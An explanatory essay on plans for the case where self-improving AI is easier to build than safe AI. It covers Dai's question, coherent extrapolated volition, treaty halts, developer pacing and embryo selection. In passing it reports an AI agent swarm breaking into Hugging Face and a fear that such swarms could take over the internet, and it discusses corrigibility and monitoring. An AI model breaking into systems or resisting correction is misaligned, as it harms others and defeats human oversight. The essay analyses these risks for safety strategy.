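# What to do if self-improving AI is easier to build than safe AI

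## The question and where it came from

A seed AI is an AI that can improve its own design, so that each version builds a more capable one. For about twenty-five years, some researchers have feared that people will learn to build such a system well before they learn to make it safe, and they have argued over what would help if that happened. Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer whose "b-money" proposal the bitcoin white paper cites, asked the question directly on 28 September 2011. His post on LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning and AI, was titled "Wanted: backup plans for 'seed AI turns out to be easy'".

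Dai asked for a goal that programmers could give to a seed AI. The goal had to make an eventual good outcome more likely, even if it was not the right goal for the rest of history, and it had to be simple enough that a team would have a good chance of specifying and programming it correctly in a fairly short time. He tentatively suggested an AI that simulates many futures of the Earth for human judges to choose between, and he admitted that many things could go wrong with it. Later writers have widened the question to include plans that involve no seed AI. In this wider sense, a backup plan is any plan that raises the chance of an eventual good outcome and can be ready before anyone has fully solved the safety problem.

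The post is one of several pieces on AI strategy that the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists between 2011 and 2013. It grew out of an argument over Dai's *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (July 2011), which proposed producing smarter people before attempting a superintelligence. Some readers replied that seed AI might turn out to be much easier than that, with nobody able to stop or delay the people building it. They thought a careful group should therefore have a design for a safe AI ready, so that it could rush to build one or persuade others to use the ideas. Dai agreed that the danger was real but disputed that preparing such a design was the way to address it.

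### The terms of the argument

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their successors with little or no human work. This might cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid and accelerating rise in capability. DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and quickly surpass human intelligence. The result would be superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking.

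Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers, or people at large, want it to pursue. In 2011 the usual term on LessWrong was Friendly AI, meaning a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), had set out a theory of it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He required that an AI behave well even when it is far beyond the human level, which rules out any safeguard that works only because the AI is unintelligent or misinformed.

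What Dai asked his readers for was, strictly, a utility function: a rule that scores outcomes, which an agent then tries to make as high as possible. The trouble lies in whatever the rule leaves out. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagined an AI that learns from the task of making humans smile and goes on to cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He also made the point with some notation. Write what people care about as a sum,

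U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x),

where x is a state of the world and each term stands for one human drive (245 is only a stand-in for "hundreds"). Programmers who manage to copy the first ten terms perfectly have still built an AI that is indifferent to the other 235. It might keep people from harm, say, at the cost of their liberty.

Yudkowsky proposed getting around this by having the AI work out the missing terms itself. Under coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. In his simplest example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in the sense that Yudkowsky calls volition, he wants box B. CEV extends this correction from one man's false belief to all of humanity's mistakes, including moral ones. The AI then acts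 where the extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough.

### Why the order of arrival matters

A safe seed AI must be able to improve itself and keep good goals as it does so, while an unsafe one only needs to be able to improve itself. The unsafe kind therefore cannot be harder to build, and anyone may build it, including a team that has never heard of the second requirement.

In 2004, Yudkowsky described how easy it might become to build self-improving AI. A team could try things until a few of them worked, without understanding why, and tack them together. It could also breed programs by directed evolution, or rely on large amounts of computing power. Cheaper chips make all of this easier every year, but he claimed they do nothing for Friendly AI, which is held back by a lack of understanding.

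Yudkowsky had pictured much the same race in 2001 as a line sinking toward a row of peaks. The line is the intelligence people need to create AI, which falls as computers get faster. The peaks are the most capable AI projects, and AI arrives when the line touches the tallest one. The intelligence needed to invent a workable theory of Friendliness does not fall. Yudkowsky was still more hopeful in 2001 than he would be three years later. He expected Friendliness to take no more than a tenth of the programming effort that went into the rest of the AI, so a careful project would fall only slightly behind a careless one. The exception was a world with so much computing power that crude methods worked as well as clever design. In that world, a single project that skipped the safety work would win, so humanity might survive with ten leading projects but not with a hundred.

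The claim that computing power does nothing for safety looks like the weakest part of the argument. Anyone who hopes to have AI systems do the alignment research is betting that it is false. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that capability is becoming easier to achieve faster than safety is.

Dai argued from the limits of human ability. People seemed to him barely clever enough to build an unsafe superintelligence, and he thought it would be a surprising coincidence if building a safe one took exactly the same intelligence. A commenter objected that knowledge accumulates, so people who can invent only windmills today may eventually build space shuttles. That is fair, but a safe AI that would have been ready in a hundred and fifty years does not help if somebody builds an unsafe one in fifty. The same discussion raised a worse possibility, that work on Friendly AI brings unsafe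 AI nearer, because ideas and code leak to less careful builders, competitive people take the project as a challenge, and the careful group may make a mistake itself.

### Why CEV makes a poor backup

Dai's first complaint about CEV was that it would come too late. Somebody has to decide which of a person's wishes count, how far to extrapolate them and how to weigh them against other people's, and then turn the answers into working code. If seed AI turns out to be easy to build, there will be no time for that.

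His second complaint was about the engineering. He could find only a couple of sentences on it in the 2004 essay. Yudkowsky calls the first version of the extrapolating procedure the "initial dynamic". It need not be perfect, only good enough to work out what procedure people would rather have in its place. Yudkowsky wrote that programmers could code it and tinker with it over years, and that it might improve itself in straightforward ways before rewriting itself entirely.

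Dai could make no sense of this. Any other AI builder could claim that their code is safe because they will be tinkering with it for years, and nobody in the Friendly AI camp would accept that. He asked why the initial dynamic would not run away in an intelligence explosion halfway through the tinkering. He was also puzzled about what the programmers would be testing during the years when the AI is still weak, since extrapolating a person's wishes seems to require something already more powerful than a person.

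The essay does include safeguards. When the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the young AI is supposed to call a programmer, suspend itself or go through a controlled shutdown rather than guess. Yudkowsky also says that the programmers should trust no component until they have seen it work better than they do. But an AI that reliably stops and asks for help has a good deal of what people now call corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown by one's overseers without resisting, and nobody knew how to build that in 2004 or in 2011. Yudkowsky more or less concedes this, since he presents CEV as what he plans to do if he first solves the harder technical problems. So Dai's objection holds against CEV as a plan to carry out in a hurry, but it is much weaker against CEV as a description of what to aim for once there is time.

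Some of Dai's readers rejected the request itself. One replied that Yudkowsky was well aware that no backup plan exists, and that "The only way to solve this problem is to solve this problem." Another went through the suggestions with heavy sarcasm, objecting that an AI restricted to small, safe actions cannot tell which actions are small and safe, and that one restricted to acting with a person's agreement must first be able to tell what counts as agreement. A third doubted that the situation would ever arise, because people would most likely discover that seed AI is easy only after somebody had switched one on.

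There is a valid point behind the sarcasm. A goal that takes one line to state in English may take a great many lines to specify in any other form, which is a problem for every simple-sounding plan. The insistence on a full solution is less convincing, because Dai was asking what to do if the full solution isn't ready in time. If nothing else would work, everyone loses in that case. That may be true, but someone would have to show it for each plan.

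### What a backup plan has to do

Dai's wording and the disagreements in the thread give three tests for a plan. It must be ready before somebody else builds an unsafe seed AI. If it is ready, it must be likely to work, meaning that the AI (or the treaty, or the smarter researchers) does what the planners intended. It must also be effective against other people's AI.

People tend to forget that last requirement. A group that builds an obedient AI and uses it to cure diseases has done nothing to stop another group from building an unsafe one. One reader in Dai's thread wanted to use a sealed-off problem-solving AI to speed up the technology for copying human brains into computers. Someone asked in reply whether that would be quick enough while others were writing seed AIs that could take off directly, and pointed out that the problem-solving AI could be stolen.

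Some invented numbers, purely for illustration, show how the tests pull against each other. Let "working" include coping with everyone else's AI, so that

chance of success = chance of being ready in time × chance of working if ready.

Suppose a full solution to alignment has a 5% chance of being ready and a 90% chance of working if it is. Its chance of success is 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5%. Now suppose a simple plan has a 60% chance of being ready but only a 20% chance of working if it is. Its chance of success is 0.60 × 0.20, or 12%, which is more than twice as high even though the plan would probably fail if people tried it.

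The simple plan's lead is fragile. It becomes the worse bet if its chance of working, p, falls below 7.5%, the point at which 0.60 × p equals 0.045. Changing one estimate could bring it that low. The 20% might be the product of a 40% chance that the AI does as intended and a 50% chance that this is enough to stop everybody else's AI. If the second figure is 15% instead, the product is 6%.

All this assumes that people have to choose between the two. Suppose instead that they can work on both without either effort taking anything from the other, and that they use the simple plan only if the full solution is not ready. If the two are independent, the total is 4.5% + 0.95 × 12%, or 15.9%, and even a simple plan well under the 7.5% line adds a little. But a simple plan that ends in a badly aimed superintelligence also destroys whatever chance the full solution still had, so the planners need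 to know when time has really run out. The reader who expected no warning doubted that they would know.

Fifteen years on, there has been some warning. Frontier developers, the companies and states that train AI models at or near the most capable level, now treat recursive self-improvement as something to plan for. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor and may never do so, but that the day could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. They wrote that Anthropic's models chiefly lack judgement in choosing goals. A month earlier Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic sells AI, and the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, quoted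 in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw some marketing in *When AI builds itself* alongside a lot of sincere belief. But Favaro and Clark also say they are least certain about how, or whether, the alignment problem gets solved in a world of self-building AI, an admission that matters most for Dai's question and is hardly good marketing.

People have given seven kinds of answer to Dai. Some would delay every developer until alignment is ready. Some would first make people smarter, through genetics or through whole brain emulation (also called uploading), which is running a detailed copy of a particular human brain on a computer. Others would build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and others a limited AI that only stops dangerous ones. Some would define the AI's goal indirectly, by pointing to a process that would find the right values instead of writing them down, and Dai's simulated Earths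 are a plan of this kind. Others would have early AI systems do the alignment research. The bleakest answer is to give up on securing a good future and try only to avoid the worst ones.

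## Delay everyone until alignment is ready

If people need longer to make AI safe than to make it capable, they can try to delay capable AI. Much of the appeal of this answer to Dai's question is its simplicity. Nobody has to write down a goal that a superintelligence could safely pursue, or get an untried kind of program right on the first attempt. A delay that applies to everyone also addresses AI built by other people, which many backup plans leave out.

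Delay improves the other plans too. Suppose that, in the invented example above, ten more years would raise the full solution's chance of being ready from 5% to 40%. Its chance of success would then rise from 4.5% to 36%, even though the solution itself is no better. Delaying unnecessarily is also a much less serious mistake than hurrying, because people would lose some years of benefits if alignment turned out to be easy, but may not get another try if they hurry and it turns out to be hard.

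Supporters of delay disagree about how much delay is needed. Some want a halt that could last decades, while others want to develop superintelligence slowly, over about ten years. Frontier developers use "pacing" to mean continuing more slowly.

### A halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team present a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence until people can build it safely. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval, and inspectors would monitor them. Smaller runs would need no permission.

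These limits would rule out training new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using such models.

To enforce the delay, governments would have to know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies and police to find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and to track new ones from the few factories that make them. Under their proposal, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. Inspectors would check whether the chips at monitored sites were running existing models or training new ones.

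The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues regret but think unavoidable. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about 3 each year. The limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are a factor of 100 apart, and 3ᵗ = 100 gives t ≈ 4.2. If research continued at its usual speed, in a little over four years anyone could build without permission what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. One good idea can shorten that time, as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself.

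The coalition would therefore ban work on more capable general AI and on anything that would defeat the inspections, but would still allow narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work. Scher and colleagues hope the coalition could keep track of them through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering.

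The halt has no end date. The coalition might lift it once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems, experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence, controls against misuse were strong, and there was a single, globally monitored project to develop AI further. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions are rather vague, so a government might well hesitate to sign a treaty without knowing what would release it. But a fixed date would defeat the purpose, since nobody knows how long alignment will take. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough.

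They also want the halt to come before anyone has trained an AI that can do much of AI research itself. After that, limits on training are not enough, because people could use existing models to find better algorithms. Governments would also have to control how people run AI. It may already be too late to halt before that point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. A halt that began now would probably need the more invasive controls that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

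### A managed slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, is a scenario in which governments slow AI down without stopping it. When the project released it in July 2026, it called this "Plan A" a recommendation, not a prediction. Larsen and his colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the plan, but they claim to predict what would happen if governments did. In their account, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without the plan and in 2040 with it. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

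The central event in the story is a deal between the United States and China in 2029. The blogger Scott Alexander listed its rules for chips in his Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and it would have to be possible to prove that they were running the code they claimed to run. Eventually the chips would carry cryptographic software that let either country stop them at any time. The aim is "mutually assured compute destruction", so that neither side can expect to win by breaking the deal.

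Although the plan is meant to slow AI development, all AI research would become public, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders. A company without a secret lead has less to gain from racing, and governments can see what is coming. Openness also makes it harder for a tiny group to become the sole owners of superintelligence, which worries the authors almost as much as misalignment.

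The companies then advance together through the 2030s. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan is to use the decade to solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. The decade would hardly feel slow, because economic growth would roughly double each year and only 8% of Americans would still have paid jobs by the mid-2030s.

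By the end of Plan A, people would hand most of the remaining problems to AI systems they trusted. One author defended this in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, but admitted that it may be very difficult to make an AI philosophically competent enough for this, and wished that the team had thought about it more carefully. So Plan A gives people about ten more years before they have to trust AI with questions that they have not answered.

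The scenario also includes alternative plans for the United States. Plan S is a halt, as in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, and Plan B applies if China will not agree. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says he would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. He would turn to Plan B only if that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. The United States would then resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

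Plan A is not clearly better than Plan S. In a reply to readers under the AI Futures Project's launch post, one author called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A."

### Pacing by the developers

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down if other developers verifiably did the same. It saw little use in pausing alone, which it said would change the front-runner without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (repeated in Downes 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's essay of the same name). A month later, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research (reprinted in TheZvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not ask anyone to use those tools yet.

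Amodei's September essay went further. He wanted to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer with nearly the access of an employee. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto recounts the hostile American and Chinese reactions to the other proposals.

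In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November what Anthropic would do on its own. It has moved pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he promised to extend the delay if safety work has not gone well enough by then. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes the reasoning that even a short wait stops a new model from going straight to work on its successor and gives people some time to study it first. Amodei would like the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let an agency lengthen that period.

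Lifland and his colleagues used their forecasting model to estimate the effect of these measures. In the model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they suspect the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one large training run while its researchers continue nearly all their other work, and they can use whatever they discover in the meantime when the run begins.

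Waiting periods do more, because they slow the research itself. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, AI would fully automate AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The delays probably arise because researchers have to keep using an older model, which puts their work about one waiting period behind, and the lag grows as slower research leads to slower improvements. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

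Amodei calls six weeks "substantial", since American developers are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks may be a large part of a company's lead but almost nothing compared with the time alignment needs, which is what Lifland is measuring it against. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and will therefore require an international deal. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. That is a reason against an American pause that China ignores. TheZvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has not said whether he would want a pause that included everyone.

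OpenAI published its own position the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, which reports that the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to do safety and security work. Later that month, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

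OpenAI wants limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, even if developers learn to align it perfectly, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold, starting with evidence that people can still monitor the models. OpenAI would set the thresholds largely by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but it does not say where the limits should lie. The proposal is closer to Plan A than to Anthropic's waiting periods, since it limits how capable AI may become and not only how quickly developers get there.

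### What a delay would cost

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a delay would mean that many people die of diseases AI could have cured. How much an eighteen-month pause would set back cancer cures was a topic on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*.

Supporters of delay reply that it leaves much AI in use. Semafor's *View* suggests that today's models could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped, given enough data centres to run them. The treaty by Scher and colleagues allows people to keep the models they have, and Plan A includes enormous growth midway through its slowdown. This is a good answer for a delay of a few years, but a weaker one for a delay of decades, because cures that today's models cannot find would have to wait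 for human researchers or specialised AI.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on its length, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose, very generously to the objection, that superintelligence would prevent all deaths from the day it arrived. Then somebody who counts only people alive today should accept a year's delay if it lowers the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Scher and colleagues argue from a risk of 10%, which they treat as a low figure. If a ten-year delay removed all of that risk, 7.5% of the people now alive would die during the delay, but it would spare an expected 10%, so it would be worthwhile. A 25-year halt would not be, because about 19% would die while waiting. If the risk were 25%, even the 25-year halt would be worthwhile. These figures overstate the deaths caused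 by any delay, because medicine will not abolish death overnight. Anyone who also counts future generations will find delay far easier to justify, because extinction would prevent them from ever living.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, look for a way to slow down with fewer drawbacks. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they argue for preparing the option now and deciding later whether to use it. The sequel, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written with colleagues, proposes that if automated research became dangerous, companies would move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads existing AI faster. Even so, they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

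### What happens when it ends

A delay can make the arrival of superintelligence more sudden. If a treaty stops people from training large models but factories go on making chips, unused computing power and ideas pile up. When the treaty ends or breaks down, developers can use them all at once, and society may have less time to react than without the delay.

Scher and colleagues chose to let existing chips survive so that people could keep using today's AI. They recognise that a country that decided to break the treaty might therefore be able to build a superintelligence quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more if governments had dismantled the chips and the factories. They rely on inspections and enforcement to compensate for this shorter delay.

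Plan A seems more exposed. One reader of the launch post noted that progress in the scenario comes mostly from additional computing power, while governments hold algorithms back. An easy discovery in algorithms would then have a much greater effect than in a world with fewer chips. Another reader preferred the opposite, with governments severely restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years.

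There is still a case for Plan A here. As one reader understood it, Plan A assumes that any slowdown treaty will eventually collapse, so the length of the delay matters less than whether alignment research gains on the rest of AI during it. If a complete halt collapses after eight years, the race resumes with more chips, whereas under Plan A people would at least have spent those years studying increasingly capable systems in public. The risk of sudden catch-up is therefore a reason to limit both chips and algorithms while letting AI advance slowly. It is hardly a reason to race now, since racing also brings more capable AI suddenly, but without the delay.

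### Who would hold the power

Whoever enforces a delay gains power. A dictator could use information about where every large collection of chips is and what every leading researcher is doing, and Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse their scheme. They argue that having no treaty would be worse, because they expect a private company would then build superintelligence with little public oversight, which might leave between one and ten people in control of it.

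Alexander replies in defense of Plan A that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax much as the plan would regulate chips. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, pharmacies record every sale, and a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14. He guesses that chip prices would rise by a few percent under Plan A.

That is convincing about chips, but it does not help much with the halt's restrictions on what people may research. One reader of the scenario *AI 2040* wanted to ban researchers from sharing their discoveries at all, and cited American secrecy about radar and nuclear weapons as evidence that such bans can work. An author replied that such a ban would probably make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another reader warned that if only the American and Chinese governments knew an efficient way to build superintelligence, each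 could use it in secret.

Pacing could also concentrate power, though less obviously, because rules that only the largest developers can afford to follow, or that they help to write, could shut everyone else out. Fist and colleagues therefore reject any new regulatory apparatus likely to concentrate power in a small set of companies. Plan A guards against this better than the halt or pacing, because publication lets outsiders catch up and either of two rival governments can stop the chips. But it gives those two governments a great deal of power, and people in other countries would have to live with their decisions.

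### Pauses that outsiders cannot check

A voluntary pause gives nobody new enforcement powers, but outsiders can hardly tell whether it is happening. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about Anthropic. No outsider saw the original November date, and none will see the training begin. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the writer believes that Anthropic did postpone something, but only Anthropic can say what and for how long. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because it exempts safety and security work and Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

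Amodei's answer is embedded evaluators, and the idea has some merit. The evaluator METR has already examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company promising to go slowly would not choose to publicise that finding. An evaluator with full access could check fairly easily which model researchers were using on a given day, but deciding whether their experiment was about capability or safety would be much harder, because the same experiment can serve both. And according to TheZvi, the developers have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

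The doubt also affects developers. OpenAI complains that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals work to comparable standards. It has begun to publish its models' perplexity so that companies have something to compare. Nathan Lambert argued on *ModelTalk* that nobody can really measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. If he is right, a company could meet an agreed threshold while its models became more dangerous in ways the measure missed.

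### What the time would be for

A delay is useful only if people learn something during it. Amodei thinks the pause some people called for in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of the time could hardly act coherently in the world or deceive anyone, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" by comparison. He believes that a slowdown of even a year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if people used the time to work on alignment.

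During its delay, Anthropic moved more people to security and monitoring and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. This work is valuable because none of a developer's safeguards apply to a stolen model. But engineers already know how to fix security holes, so the fixes are little evidence about whether more time would produce ideas for aligning a superintelligence, which nobody yet knows how to do.

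Scher and colleagues want to use the delay mainly for alignment, and to let governments deal with misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power. A reader of *AI 2040* wanted to use it to make people more intelligent. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put more hope in gradually stronger AI, which they would study and eventually use for help.

Amodei's argument about the bacteria is a weaker objection to a halt now than it was in 2023. The objection is that people who stop building stronger models also stop learning from them. If the most important failures appear only in AI much more capable than today's, researchers could spend decades studying systems that do not show them. But the treaty would leave researchers the models that already exist, and by Amodei's own account there is still a lot to learn from those.

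## Make people smarter first

In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, Dai suggested producing many more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, whose IQ he put at 180 or above, and trying to delay all significant AI work until they were old enough to work on the safety problem. He thought cloning or embryo selection could produce such people. He also considered drugs, brain surgery, and uploading people first and then improving their minds as software. He thought the future would be more likely to reflect some human values if an effort to make people smarter went wrong than if an attempt at Friendly AI did.

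### The intelligence threshold

Dai supposed that below some level of intelligence, people have almost no chance of building a safe superintelligence. If the job took at least ten people with IQs of 200, for example, nobody should attempt it until those people existed. He saw no reason why building an unsafe superintelligence should require the same level. He also guessed that the risk of building an unsafe AI by accident first rises and then falls as builders become more intelligent, because the least intelligent can't get anything to work and the most intelligent foresee their mistakes. He thought people in 2011 were probably in the middle range, where this risk is high.

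The windmill objection is that knowledge accumulates, so the same minds can do more each century. Dai's partial answer was that someone can invent a windmill with mechanical intuition and trial and error, but a space shuttle needs higher mathematics, which people below a certain ability cannot learn. The lack of trial and error may matter more than the mathematics, because a team trying to build a safe superintelligence may not survive its first serious error and so has to understand much more in advance.

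It is less clear that a higher IQ would supply that understanding. One view at MIRI was that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could solve the problem in 50 to 150 years if nobody was racing them, and that if they failed, it would probably be because they lacked philosophical skill and good judgement. Those may not improve much with IQ above about 140. *SRG 4*, a set of notes for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists the relation between IQ and the ability to avoid catastrophic errors as an open research question. If the two are only weakly related, selecting people for high test scores could produce excellent engineers who build self-improving AI sooner without making it safe.

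### The 747 and the bird

Yudkowsky (2008) had already explained, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, why he chose to work on AI instead of enhancement. He compared enhancement to enlarging a live bird to the size of a Boeing 747, and thought that building a 747 from scratch, though hard, would be easier. People who do not understand flight may want to start with the bird because it can already fly, but they cannot enlarge it without learning the aerodynamics they hoped to avoid.

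He applied this to uploading. A simulation of a brain has to copy any biological detail that might affect thought, so it needs far more computing power than the brain itself. Anyone able to scan a brain that finely would also have had very detailed pictures of neural circuits for some years. To make the upload smarter, they would have to know what the parts of the brain do and how they contribute to intelligence. All this would help someone build AI, so he expected AI to come first. He also doubted that milder methods, such as raising an average person's IQ to 140, were worth the trouble when one could look for an extremely smart person to work on the problem.

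Yudkowsky would have been pleased to see people with enhanced intelligence build a Friendly AI before anyone else built an unfriendly one. But he would not stop his own work to wait for them, because waiting could be fatal if AI is easier than enhancement, and his work does no harm if AI is far harder.

Dai replied that this overlooks a plausible case in which unsafe AI and enhancement are about equally hard and Friendly AI is much harder. Work on Friendly AI would then take people and money from enhancement, and it might also hasten unsafe AI through the leaks and mistakes he feared. He added that enhancement, unlike safe AI, might be easier than unsafe AI, so it could arrive first.

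That is a good argument for enhancement when nobody knows how hard either approach is. But it doesn't cover the case Dai asked about two months later, in which seed AI turns out to be easy. If seed AI is much easier than enhancement, the smarter people arrive too late. Enhancement can then be a backup plan only if something like a treaty holds back AI development, or if a limited AI speeds up the biology or the brain scanning.

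### Choosing embryos

In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs and can test the genes of each embryo before choosing one to implant. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated how much choosing for intelligence could raise a child's IQ. The study simulated 10 million couples, assuming that the IQs of one couple's potential children have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 7.5 points (described in *Choose the best of your virtual children*, 2016). With that assumption, choosing the best of ten embryos gains an average of 11.5 IQ points over choosing at random.

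A short formula gives the same figure:

gain = 7.5 × e(n),

where e(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. For ten embryos e is 1.54, which gives 11.5 points. For 100 it is 2.51, or 18.8 points, and for 1,000 it is 3.24, or 24.3 points. A hundred times as many embryos therefore only about doubles the gain.

All this assumes a perfect genetic test. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen used data from 2016 and 2017 and got much smaller gains. He estimated that choosing among ten embryos would add at most 9 IQ points if the test measured only common genetic variants, and about 3 with the best test of 2016. Some embryos are also lost to freezing, failed implantation or miscarriage. After accounting for these losses in two groups of real patients, he expected gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points.

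The tests have improved since, and companies now sell them. Noema's *Optimized Offspring* describes a market in which parents who can afford it buy predictions of their embryos' intelligence as well as their health. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that researchers have to check these predictions on siblings, because a prediction can look accurate just by identifying families with social advantages. A commenter at the online magazine Aporia said that a reported advantage of 9 points from ten embryos is roughly what Branwen had thought possible with much older data. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* is more sceptical, and simulates selection for a trait with a heritability within families of 0.14. If IQ had the same heritability, half of that variance would be between one couple's embryos, and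 choosing the best of ten embryos with a perfect test would gain about 15 × √0.07 × 1.54, or 6 points. Many patients have only about five embryos to choose from.

Even the full 11.5 points would help Dai's plan less than it might seem. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 20 million has an IQ of 180 or more, or roughly six of the 130 million children born each year. Choosing among ten embryos gives a couple at most ten chances of having such a child instead of one, so even if every couple in the world did it, there would be at most about sixty a year.

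Cloning could raise intelligence more. Branwen expects a clone of an exceptional donor to gain 3 to 4 standard deviations (45 to 60 IQ points), and nobody would need to know which genes matter. But many countries forbid human cloning, and scientists have done very little research on it.

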